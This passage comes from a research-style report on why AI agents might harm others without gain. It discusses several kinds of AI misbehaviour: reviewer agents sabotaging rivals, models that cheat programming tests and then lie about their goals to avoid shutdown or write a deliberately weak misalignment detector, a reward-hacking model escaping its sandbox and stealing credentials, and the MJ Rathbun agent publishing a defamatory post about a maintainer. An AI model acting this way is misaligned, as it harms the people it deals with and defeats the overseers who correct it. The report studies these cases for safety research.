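A narrow range is dangerous because agents have to guess what their opponents will accept. An opponent without spite would accept an offer of 40, but one with an α of 0.5 would reject it, and both sides would then expect to get 30. If only one of the two is spiteful, the range is 40/(1 + α) wide, or about 27 at α = 0.5 and 20 at α = 1. A developer can therefore make agreement easier by removing spite from its own system, even if the developer can't influence the other system.

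The Center worries most about a conflict between very powerful systems, where a failure to agree could destroy much of what people value, or the winner might cause vast suffering. It adds that spite could also stop well-intentioned AI systems from forming an alliance against a dangerous one.

### Punishments that training never tests

Competition can also produce extremely harsh punishment without rewarding harshness. Game theorists call a strategy "grim trigger" if it cooperates until the other side cheats once and then punishes it forever. If two agents both use it, neither has a reason to cheat, so they cooperate in every game and the punishment never happens.

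Training adjusts an agent based on the results of its actions. Suppose cheating occurs in a fraction *p* of the training games, and in those games an agent that punishes forever scores *L* points lower than one that punishes briefly and proportionately. The harsher agent's average score is then lower by *p* × *L*. If *p* is 0, the two agents score the same however large *L* is, so training can't select between them.

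After deployment, somebody will eventually break an agreement, perhaps by mistake. If a haulier's lorry breaks down, an agent that has cooperated perfectly in a million practice negotiations may spend months trying to ruin the haulier. The company using the agent could learn almost nothing about this risk from its clean record, because nobody broke an agreement in those negotiations.

An agent with such a policy may just be following a rule that once deterred cheating, rather than acting out of spite. But the Center suggests that training may more easily produce a simple desire to hurt cheaters than a calculation of when punishment will do any good.

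### What multi-agent experiments have found

Language models sometimes harm rivals more than their instructions justify. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an academic conference where authors review their competitors' papers. Fifty agents played ten rounds, and ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five allies. A reviewer could sabotage a rival's paper by scoring it two levels below its honest score, at a small risk of an audit and a temporary ban.

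With a fixed limit on submissions, ring members running on a DeepSeek model sabotaged outsiders 75 percent of the times they could, compared with 12 percent for reviewers outside the rings. For a Qwen model, the rates were 30 and 13 percent. Sabotage served the members' goal of getting the whole ring's papers accepted. Removing a rival's paper opens a place that any of the five allies might fill, which makes sabotage about five times as valuable at the same risk.

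Li and colleagues then told the members to count only their own papers. This removed the extra incentive, but some of the extra sabotage remained. DeepSeek members sabotaged outsiders 39 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for other reviewers. For Qwen, the rates were 26 and 15 percent. A simple numerical agent that maximised its payoff showed no such effect.

This looks like group-directed spite, but the members may have kept helping their allies despite the instruction. The experiment also involved no training, so competition during it can't have selected for the bias. The models already had the bias, probably from human writing.

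Changing how agents are scored can greatly affect how often they harm a peer. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested models in a simulated workplace where the listed actions included interfering with a peer's work. Three models never interfered in 52 episodes each when only their own result counted, but did so in 3 to 20 episodes when they had to beat the peer. That harm was instrumental, because interfering improved a model's relative score.

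Other experiments trained the models themselves with reinforcement learning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of models on three games in which both players do best by cooperating. Each model's reward was its own points, and all of the models became greedy. In one game, each player privately knew how much the coins were worth to it, and the players could exchange messages before proposing a split. The trained agents told each other the truth and then demanded every coin.

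The selection example would predict greed. The training algorithm compared a player's points with the same player's points in other games that began identically, so the player gained nothing from an opponent's loss. But demanding more was always advantageous in these games, so their results couldn't show whether an agent wanted the coins or wanted its opponent to go without.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents punish one another between rounds and found little sign of vengeance. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. Some agents punished the most generous players more, which looks malicious, but the pattern reversed with model size and changed with the wording. In a transcript from *neuralFOMO* (2025), however, a Qwen model gave up four points to lower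 the score of an opponent that had just made an aggressive move.

Harm can look spiteful when an agent is only reasoning badly. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a survival simulation in which an agent that researchers had told to be selfish repeatedly attacked another selfish agent, which never hit back. The attacker gained nothing, and a coalition of other agents later killed it. But its written reasoning was that the victim would compete with it to reproduce, so its motive was strategic even though the strategy was poor.

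The kind of competition matters too. In a simulation in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks disappeared when agents competed to reproduce rather than to survive. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) reports that models in debates became inflammatory and aggressive once they were told they were competing, though this may have been a tactic for winning.

Playing competitive games can also change how a model describes itself, even though the games only add text to its context and leave its weights unchanged. Chang and colleagues found that after five rounds against other copies of itself, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with more of a set of Machiavellian statements (up 14 percentage points) and more of a set typical of psychopathy (up 9 points). Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with the Machiavellian statements fell by 9 points.

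Earlier researchers trained small networks from scratch, so human writing can't explain how their agents behaved. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that conflict could emerge when agents competed for shared resources. In the survival game described in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023), agents learned to avoid hurting their opponents, and killings almost vanished. But in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), training alongside extremely aggressive agents made others fairly aggressive, although they received no special reward for aggression and still mainly sought territory.

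There is therefore good evidence that competition makes agents harm rivals, but only weak evidence that it makes them spiteful. None of these experiments tested whether a language model trained to beat its rivals keeps hurting them once doing so leaves it worse off.

### Changing the training

The simplest remedy the Center proposes is to score agents on their own results. In the selection example, an agent that commits the harmful act then loses a point no matter how many agents there are.

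Scoring agents relative to each other can reward sabotage when they are also able to interfere with each other, as when they share computers or review each other's work. A common form of reinforcement learning for language models also uses relative scores. It compares several answers to the same question and strengthens the better ones, but none of the answers gains by sabotage if they can't affect each other.

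Scoring agents separately also helps less when they compete for something scarce. At Li and colleagues' conference, only about a quarter of papers could succeed, so each author stood to gain when another failed. In a version with numerical agents, the researchers let authors with higher past scores submit more papers. Sabotage rose from 10 percent of opportunities to 61 percent, because a low score now hurt a rival in later rounds too. A developer would have to check the whole environment for competition, as well as the reward.

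Another remedy is to replace zero-sum tasks, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, with other tasks that teach the same skills. This may be difficult for bargaining or cyber defence, which involve opponents. The Center would also keep some competitive safety methods, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. It is more worried about games like Chicken, in which a player gains an advantage by seeming willing to accept a disaster.

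Developers can also filter the human examples an agent learns from, screening for zero-sum bargaining as well as revenge. The Center points out that negotiators often treat a deal as zero-sum when both sides could gain. An agent inferring what these negotiators want might conclude that they value the other side's loss, even if they only misunderstood the deal.

None of these changes would fix a punishment that training never triggers. For that, the Center proposes searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses. A developer could have simulated partners break a small share of agreements, some by accident, and reward the agent for responding proportionately and then stopping. This would also show whether the agent can tell deliberate cheating from an accident, such as a lorry getting a flat tyre. Deciding what counts as proportionate is difficult, since the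 Center wants agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour when doing so serves a purpose.

### Whether a less spiteful AI is easier to exploit

The main objection to removing spite is that spite may be useful. In the bargaining example, an agent with an α of 0.5 refuses anything below about 43 units, while one without spite accepts an offer just over 30. An opponent who knows that a developer has removed the spite can offer about 13 units less.

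The Center expects this effect to be small, because the opponent has to find out about the change and respond to it. If the opponent doesn't know, or has already committed to an offer, spite only adds fights. An agent facing a fixed offer of 35 does better to accept it than to fight for an expected 30. The Center also thinks its remedies matter most when developers have failed to give an AI system good goals. In that case, people have less reason to worry that the system will get a bad deal.

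Piche and colleagues provide evidence that agents can protect themselves without becoming permanently hostile. In the game with messages, agents trained to maximise both players' total points earned 17.5 per round against greedy opponents, who earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how an opponent benefits, earned 26.2 while their greedy opponents earned 30.0. In one example, an agent answered a greedy proposal with one of its own, then returned to cooperation when its opponent did.

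So an agent can defend itself without punishing forever, although the method isn't fully reliable. In one of the three games, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. Advantage Alignment also adds a term to training that depends on how well the agent has done recently. The term encourages actions that benefit the opponent when the agent has done well, and actions that hurt the opponent when it has done badly. This resembles vengefulness in the formula for spite, where α turns positive after bad treatment. The agents may have learned only to earn more points by influencing the opponent, but resisting exploitation doesn't show that they are free of spite.

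### Whether early motives last

These remedies are less useful if later training erases their effects. The Center considers two possibilities. If training is highly path-dependent, its order matters, and motives that form early may become lasting goals that a capable agent then protects. Developers would have to prevent spite before that happens. If order makes little difference, the final goals depend mainly on what the whole training process rewards and what networks learn easily. An early friendly phase would then do little good, but choosing a reward that doesn't favour spite could still help.

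Several recent experiments found that the order of training data matters. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) compared copies of a small model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy ended on ordinary web text and the other on text about safety. After the same instruction training, they behaved almost identically. The same further training then cut refusals of harmful requests by 32 percentage points in the web copy and 24 in the safety copy, a protection that appeared only when the safety text came last.

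Two agents might be equally civil before competitive training but differ in hostility afterward, which is a problem for anyone who relies on tests between stages.

The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model that had learned compassion for animals from invented documents and scored 60 percent on a test of it. Supervised training on general helpfulness reduced the score to 36 percent. After the same kind of training on programming, the score was 65 percent, not a significant change. If training affects spite the way it affected compassion, a long course of programming exercises might not reduce spite either.

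Bad tendencies may be less durable than good ones. Tice and colleagues trained a model on stories of badly behaved AI throughout pretraining, and it chose bad actions less often than the ordinary model once both had gone through post-training. They suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added such stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the damage lasted.

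Very early training may matter less. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked when one model gave in to users' opinions. Through most of pretraining, the pattern had a correlation of 0.15 or less with the pattern at the end, and it came close to that pattern only in the final stage.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a theory of how a disposition can last and still fail occasionally. If a learner keeps a running tally of its observations, reversing a disposition built on *n* of them takes about *n* contrary ones, but the first lapse typically comes after only about √(2*n* log 2). A disposition built on 10,000 observations would take about 10,000 to reverse but might lapse after about 118. If this also applied to spite, a few kind acts early in retraining would be poor evidence that the spite had gone. The paper also proposes training a language model on good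 conduct and on pure task completion in both orders, which would test the theory directly.

These results concern refusals, compassion or answers to questions, mostly in small models, and none concerns a goal that an agent tries to protect. Still, they suggest that the last stages of training deserve the most attention. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, so any competition between agents is likely to come late, with little training afterwards to correct what the agents learn from it.

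## Tracing harm to narrow training and faulty rewards

Training can also make a model hostile when it has no rival to beat. This could happen because a developer made a mistake in the reward, or because training on one narrow task unexpectedly changed the model's behaviour everywhere else.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained an early language model, GPT-2, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of four continuations, and a separate reward model learned to predict their choices. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains, the researchers combined the predicted rating with a penalty:

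score = *r* − β × drift

Here *r* is the predicted rating, drift is how far the model's writing has moved from the original GPT-2's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the text readable. Without it, training produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Then a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole score would have given −*r* + β × drift, which rewards gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still worked normally, and the model trained on

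score = −*r* − β × drift

The model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit material very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that, even when given an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

Reversing the sign can have a large effect. Under the intended score, the best strategy multiplies the original probability of each continuation by *e* to the power *r*/β. Suppose β is 1, and the original GPT-2 was equally likely to write a continuation rated +2 and one rated −2. The trained model should then write the pleasant one about 55 times as often as the unpleasant one, and reversing the sign should reverse that ratio.

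A reversed reward differs from a merely inaccurate one. The same researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarize articles, using a reward that was roughly right. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the raters preferred sentences copied wholesale, and one model exploited this flaw by copying whole sentences 98 percent of the time on news stories. A reversed reward is wrong everywhere, and improving the reward model makes the result worse, because the model gets better information about what people hate.

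Nothing suggests that GPT-2 wanted to offend anyone. The score had directly rewarded offensive text, so training made it more probable, and the model produced it whatever the passage was about. At most, this was a hostile display with no further aim.

### Insecure code and violent advice

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes harmful answers that nobody had rewarded. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 invented requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. In one example, the code copied a file and then gave every user of the computer permission to change it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 percent of new programming requests.

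The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. It advised a bored user to look for expired medicine that might make them feel woozy. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers.

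The trained model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For GPT-4.1, the newest model in the study, the rate was about 50 percent. Weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers selected the questions, so these rates don't measure how often the models would give misaligned answers in ordinary conversations.

Training on other narrow tasks had similar results. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports led to misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. They also trained GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences that another copy of the model had written after being told to be evil. The training data left out that instruction, but the sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. This also caused emergent misalignment, though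 mainly when the questions were formatted like the training data.

The model gains nothing by telling a stranger to hire a hitman. The husband's death wouldn't help it write insecure code, obtain resources or avoid replacement. Its training was supervised, so it learned to make its answers more like the examples and wasn't scored on them. None of the examples was about marriage. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", which distinguishes it from reward hacking and from the pursuit of a wrong goal. That makes it one of the best candidates for harm without an instrumental payoff, although it doesn't show that the model wanted anyone to suffer.

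### Why a harmless reason prevents the effect

In the most informative experiment, the insecure code stayed the same, but the user explicitly asked for security flaws, for example for teaching. Training on these examples didn't cause the broad misalignment, and neither did training on secure code. So the flawed code alone can't explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the assistant appears to have.

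If training selects a persona that fits the examples, the reason for a flawed answer could matter. Suppose an untrustworthy assistant would slip a flaw into someone's code nine times in ten, and a trustworthy one would do so by mistake one time in ten. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is untrustworthy by nine. But if a teacher asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so the answer wouldn't help distinguish them. Training doesn't calculate these odds, but it might have a similar effect.

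Betley and colleagues also compared the models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The second group complied but didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing explicit requests for harm, yet volunteered harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for them. This combination would be strange in an evil agent, which is a reason to be careful about calling the models evil.

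### How far the effect spreads

Later experiments suggest that emergent misalignment is less general than its name implies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to show it more strongly (a correlation of 0.67), which fits Betley and colleagues' finding that weaker models hardly showed it. These results therefore offer little reassurance to companies that use the most capable models.

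The effect also depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran training examples and test questions through models before the harmful training and recorded the models' internal activity. They used these recordings to measure how far each question was from the average training example, then checked how harmful the answers became after training. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset, including the 2026 model Qwen3.5-27B. The correlation was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so it probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to a single question.

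Format mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code without changing its content, it had much less effect on the model's other answers. Across their tests, using code format instead of advice format roughly halved the effect. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect, with their model giving misaligned answers more often when asked to answer inside a Python template.

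Even the length of the training answers can mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

These results narrow the original claim but don't refute it. A model trained on insecure code can still give dangerous advice about a marriage, but a developer can't assume the danger will be equal in every context or occur in every model.

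Researchers disagree more about whether stopping training early would help. Betley and colleagues found no simple stopping point for a Qwen model, because the misalignment kept increasing while the model was still improving at its task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that most models mastered the task before becoming misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90 percent of the performance. The difference may come from the models or the data. A developer can find out whether stopping early would work for a particular model by checking several saved versions instead of only the last one.

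Pretraining a model on documents about well-behaved AI doesn't seem to protect it from becoming misaligned through narrow training. Tice and colleagues trained their four small models on three of the harmful datasets, and each dataset made all four misaligned, even the one that had behaved best after this pretraining. Developers therefore still need to retest a well-behaved model after narrow training.

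### Cheating on programming tests

Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad examples. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research tested whether a model could become misaligned by learning to cheat during fairly realistic training. The study is titled *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (reinforcement learning), according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

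The researchers taught a pretrained model about possible cheats, either through invented documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic uses to develop Claude. One cheat makes a program quit before any test can fail and send a signal that means success, so the program gets full marks without solving the problem.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When someone asked about its goals, its private reasoning included a goal of hacking Anthropic's servers and the conclusion that admitting this would get it shut down. It then made up a harmless answer. When the researchers asked it to help with the study's code, it wrote a deliberately weak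 tool for detecting misalignment.

Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, reports that these behaviours appeared at the same point in training as the cheating. Removing examples of cheating from the training data didn't prevent them, but removing the opportunity to cheat did. When cheating worked only half the time, the misalignment was about half as severe. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave on programming tasks, so a developer who tested only conversation could easily miss the problem.

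Much of this harm looks instrumental. A model that lies about its goals to avoid shutdown is protecting itself, and a weak detector would help it escape notice. Cooperating with criminals is harder to explain as a means to a high score. The study shows that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour, including behaviour that training never rewarded, but it is less direct evidence of cruelty than the advice about the husband.

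### Giving the model permission to cheat

The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method they called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved much less in other situations. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports a reduction of roughly 75 to 90 percent, even when the model cheated more than 99 percent of the time. Strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse.

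The explanation is probably the same as for the teacher who asks for insecure code. Rewarding a model for cheating after a warning strengthens behaviour that fits a disobedient character, whereas the same cheat done with permission fits a character who follows instructions. A developer who forbids cheating but still rewards it may therefore do more damage than one who says nothing. Anthropic uses prompts that permit cheating in Claude's actual training as a backstop, in case some cheating goes undetected.

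Permission prompts might prevent one route to malice, but they don't remove an AI's instrumental reasons for harm. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who joked that an AI with permission might still disempower people for convergent instrumental reasons, but "probably won't torture us for eternity". A threat model should likewise separate malice from power-seeking.

Common remedies may also hide some of the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that they can leave misalignment that appears only when some feature of the context triggers it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the triggers include harmless prompts, although the remedies also make the triggered behaviour less common. It adds that researchers can still bring out the bad behaviour in models trained with permission, and that in other experiments this method made two of six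 models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so outsiders couldn't simply repeat the study. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute using openly available Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to cheat in most setups, but they became broadly misaligned much less consistently.

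One version of the smallest Olmo model misbehaved 65 percent of the time on a test called Frame Colleague, but 2.5 to 5.5 percent of the time on three other tests. Framing a colleague harms a particular person, but the model might do it to avoid blame. If a general wish to harm people had caused the 65 percent rate, we would expect higher rates on the other tests too.

Teaching models about the cheats made two of the four more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic had not found this effect. In these two models, text about cheating may have caused some of the misalignment usually attributed to the reward.

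Permission prompts didn't clearly help either. Golechha and colleagues tested them on only one model, and some of the highest misalignment appeared with the prompts. The researchers suggest two possible explanations for the inconsistency. Their training used only three simple cheats, which a model might memorize without learning anything general about its character. Open models may also have a less clearly defined assistant persona, so bad behaviour might be weaker evidence of the assistant's character.

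In an earlier experiment with simpler training, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025, *School of Reward Hacks*) trained models to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks. Some of the resulting models encouraged users to poison their husbands. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say it should be confirmed with more realistic training.

Anthropic has since run a larger experiment, with a different result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model as large as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons because it expected this to satisfy whatever was grading it. Before learning to cheat, the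 model had never made an unauthorized attack in these tests.

Yet Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving wouldn't raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire for a high score. Under the classification used for the furniture company's agent, all of this harm is instrumental, however severe. So faulty rewards can produce at least two kinds of model: one that does harm unprompted and for no benefit, and one that is dangerous only when harm raises its score.

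### Persona vectors

If narrow training changes a model's character, the change may be visible inside the network. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. They found the "evil" vector much as Anthropic found its anger vector, by subtracting a model's average activity under instructions to be kind from its average under instructions to be evil.

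According to Li and colleagues' summary, Chen and colleagues found that narrow training shifted models along such directions, and that these shifts could explain emergent misalignment. A developer could therefore check for a shift towards "evil" before trying to guess which questions will bring out bad answers.

Steering can also change the behaviour. Subtracting the evil vector while the model is running should make its answers less harmful. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during training and removes it when training ends. If the added vector already pushes the model's activity towards evil, training on harmful examples changes the weights less in that direction. Permission prompts work similarly, because they also account for the bad behaviour with something temporary rather than a lasting change in the assistant's character.

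Betley and colleagues report that steering of this kind can substantially reduce emergent misalignment. *Steering RL Training* points out that the promising results come from supervised training and that researchers know less about steering during reinforcement learning. This gap is important because models usually learn to cheat during reinforcement learning.

### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for emergent misalignment: training selected a malicious persona, training strengthened an internal feature that many kinds of bad behaviour share, or the model is malfunctioning and its answers only look malicious.

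Malfunction explains some of the results but not the main one. Golechha and colleagues found that earlier tests had counted gibberish, confusion and deflection from small models as misalignment. In another experiment cited by Betley and colleagues, misalignment from training on incorrect answers written by people was closely associated with incoherence. But Betley and colleagues removed incoherent answers before calculating their 20 percent figure. Advice to hire a hitman, for example, is fluent and answers the question. If training on flawed code simply damaged a model, the damage should also appear when a teacher asks for the code in the training examples.

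There is better evidence for a shared feature. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger after narrow training and was active even on unrelated questions. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice developed very similar misalignment directions, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that the researchers could remove to reduce the bad behaviour. Most of the similarities were above 0.8, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

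Li and colleagues showed that this doesn't hold for all training data. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 percent. A single shared feature can't easily explain these opposite effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that, even where directions are similar, the earlier work left open whether the same components of the network produce them.

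Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model has switched to an evil persona. They compared models trained on insecure code with ordinary models prompted to be evil. If the training had caused a complete change of character, both groups should misbehave in similar situations.

| How the model became harmful | Correlation between distance and harm | Average harm score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
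| Training on insecure code | −0.75 | 28 |
| An instruction to be evil | −0.08 | 50 |
| Eight evil answers as examples in the prompt | +0.43 | 17 |

On average, only the trained models were clearly worse on questions close to the training data. This is good evidence against a complete switch, but the averages cover four models that differed greatly. Telling the Olmo model to be evil gave a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as training did. A persona learned in training might also be more sensitive to context than one set by an instruction.

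Distance alone doesn't explain why the user's reason matters. A request for insecure code for a class is probably quite close to an ordinary programming request, and the training answers are identical in both cases, but only training on the ordinary requests causes broad misalignment. The apparent intent of the answers may determine what the model learns, and distance may then predict where that lesson spreads.

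The best explanation probably combines a persona with its context. Narrow training seems to teach the model that the assistant is someone who harms users in situations like these, and the network represents this through internal features. The essay *RL creates split personas* proposes something similar for reinforcement learning: a model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in a given context. The essay describes this view as far from proven, but the view would explain why Anthropic's model behaved well in conversation but not when programming, and why Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when nothing was grading it.

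### Whether the models want to do harm

None of these experiments shows a lasting wish to hurt people. Betley and colleagues' main test collected separate answers to short questions, so the model had no chance to follow up on its advice, face consequences for giving it, or stop once the damage was done. A model that wanted the husband dead could have given the same answer as one that had learned to write like a bad adviser.

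The inconsistency of the answers also counts against a lasting wish to cause harm, because a model with a firm intention should answer more consistently. If a model gives harmful answers in 20 percent of attempts at the same question, variance makes up 80 percent of its error by Hägele and colleagues' measure, and if it does so in 50 percent, variance makes up half. These figures are only a guide, since real rates differ between questions.

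Li and colleagues found a more striking inconsistency when they added one or a few random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of Betley and colleagues' questions. The additions hardly changed what the questions meant, but the average harm score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 across the versions, depending on the model. Such small changes wouldn't usually affect whether a person who wants to hurt someone still wants to.

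Anthropic's 2025 model and Hacker-Opus were more persistent and carried out harmful plans over many steps. But the sabotage probably helped Anthropic's model avoid detection, and the attacks helped Hacker-Opus get a high score. Most evidence of sustained harm comes from models that had something to gain, and the evidence for harm without a payoff is mostly short answers.

A model can harm a company even if it has no lasting goal of harming anyone. Suppose the furniture company trains its agent on old emails in which its staff misled hauliers. The agent might learn that it is the sort of assistant that mistreats people it deals with, and send a cruel message to a dispatcher when a negotiation looks enough like those emails. The company is most likely to discover this by testing the agent on messages in the same format as the training data. It could easily miss the problem if it only asks the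 agent general questions about its values.

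## Reading incidents and red-team records for motive

If the furniture company's agent sends a cruel message, the company will have to work out why from its own records, such as logs, emails and the agent's working notes. People who study published incidents usually have less evidence. A reviewer can use signs of motive, such as harm beyond what the goal required, only after learning what happened and what else the system could have done.

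### A procedure for coding a record

Researchers use the word "coding" for sorting records into categories by fixed rules. Coding a record for motive takes six steps.

1. Rebuild the sequence. Put the actions in order and note what the system knew at each point. Logs that the system couldn't alter are worth more than its own account.
2. List the options the system had, including doing nothing.
3. Ask what each option would have gained, given what the system believed at the time.
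4. Read the system's stated reasons as evidence, but don't take them as the answer.
5. Give each act its own verdict, and allow "mixed" and "can't tell".
6. Have a second person code the record without seeing the first person's verdicts.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) uses similar evidence to judge why models misbehave in simulated workplaces, and also compares nearly identical runs. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, and never wrote that this was fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. Since the model could recognise the problem, ignorance is a weaker explanation for the first run than that transcript alone might suggest.

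The second coder matters because motive is a judgement, and two people can agree often just by chance. If each calls 80 percent of cases instrumental and the rest expressive, they would agree on 68 percent even if they assigned the labels at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

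Coders who agree on 84 percent of these cases have a kappa of 0.5, which is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an AI agent wrote an angry blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The incident is a good case for the whole procedure because the agent left a public trail. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act through its own accounts with little supervision.

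The agent proposed a small change to matplotlib on 10 February, according to the copy of its request in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. It cited tests in which the new code ran up to 36 percent faster. Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in each contribution. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners.

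The agent then searched Shambaugh's past work and found that the project had accepted a 25 percent speed-up from him. It published a post that accused him of hypocrisy, prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom", and that included some invented details. It linked to the post in a comment on the closed request, addressing Shambaugh by username. It logged the episode in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), under headings that included "Counterattack". In a third post, also dated 11 February, it apologized, writing that it had been "personal and unfair" and should have asked for clarification. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the apology.

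### Who was acting

A reviewer can't code a motive without knowing whose it is. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent asked about comments from other programmers, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering or reading the attack, and claimed to have written only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported the negative reaction.

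The operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces on The Shamblog, is less clear than that summary suggests. Between two denials, the operator writes, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A missing "not" is by far the most likely explanation, but a reviewer should record the line as written. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so outsiders don't know which one wrote the post.

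Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted autonomously at 75 percent. He gives a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI or prompted it by hand in a chat session. On The Shamblog, he describes the agent's activity as good evidence of autonomy, because it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It also produced two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched and written them.

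This evidence is stronger against the 5 percent possibility than against the 20 percent one. Continuous activity shows that a machine was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it a message at any time. No one can check the operator's story, and the agent's own account isn't much help. In a later comment, the agent wrote that the advice to stop arguing came after the incident, which fits the operator's version, but the agent also implied that it had deployed itself.

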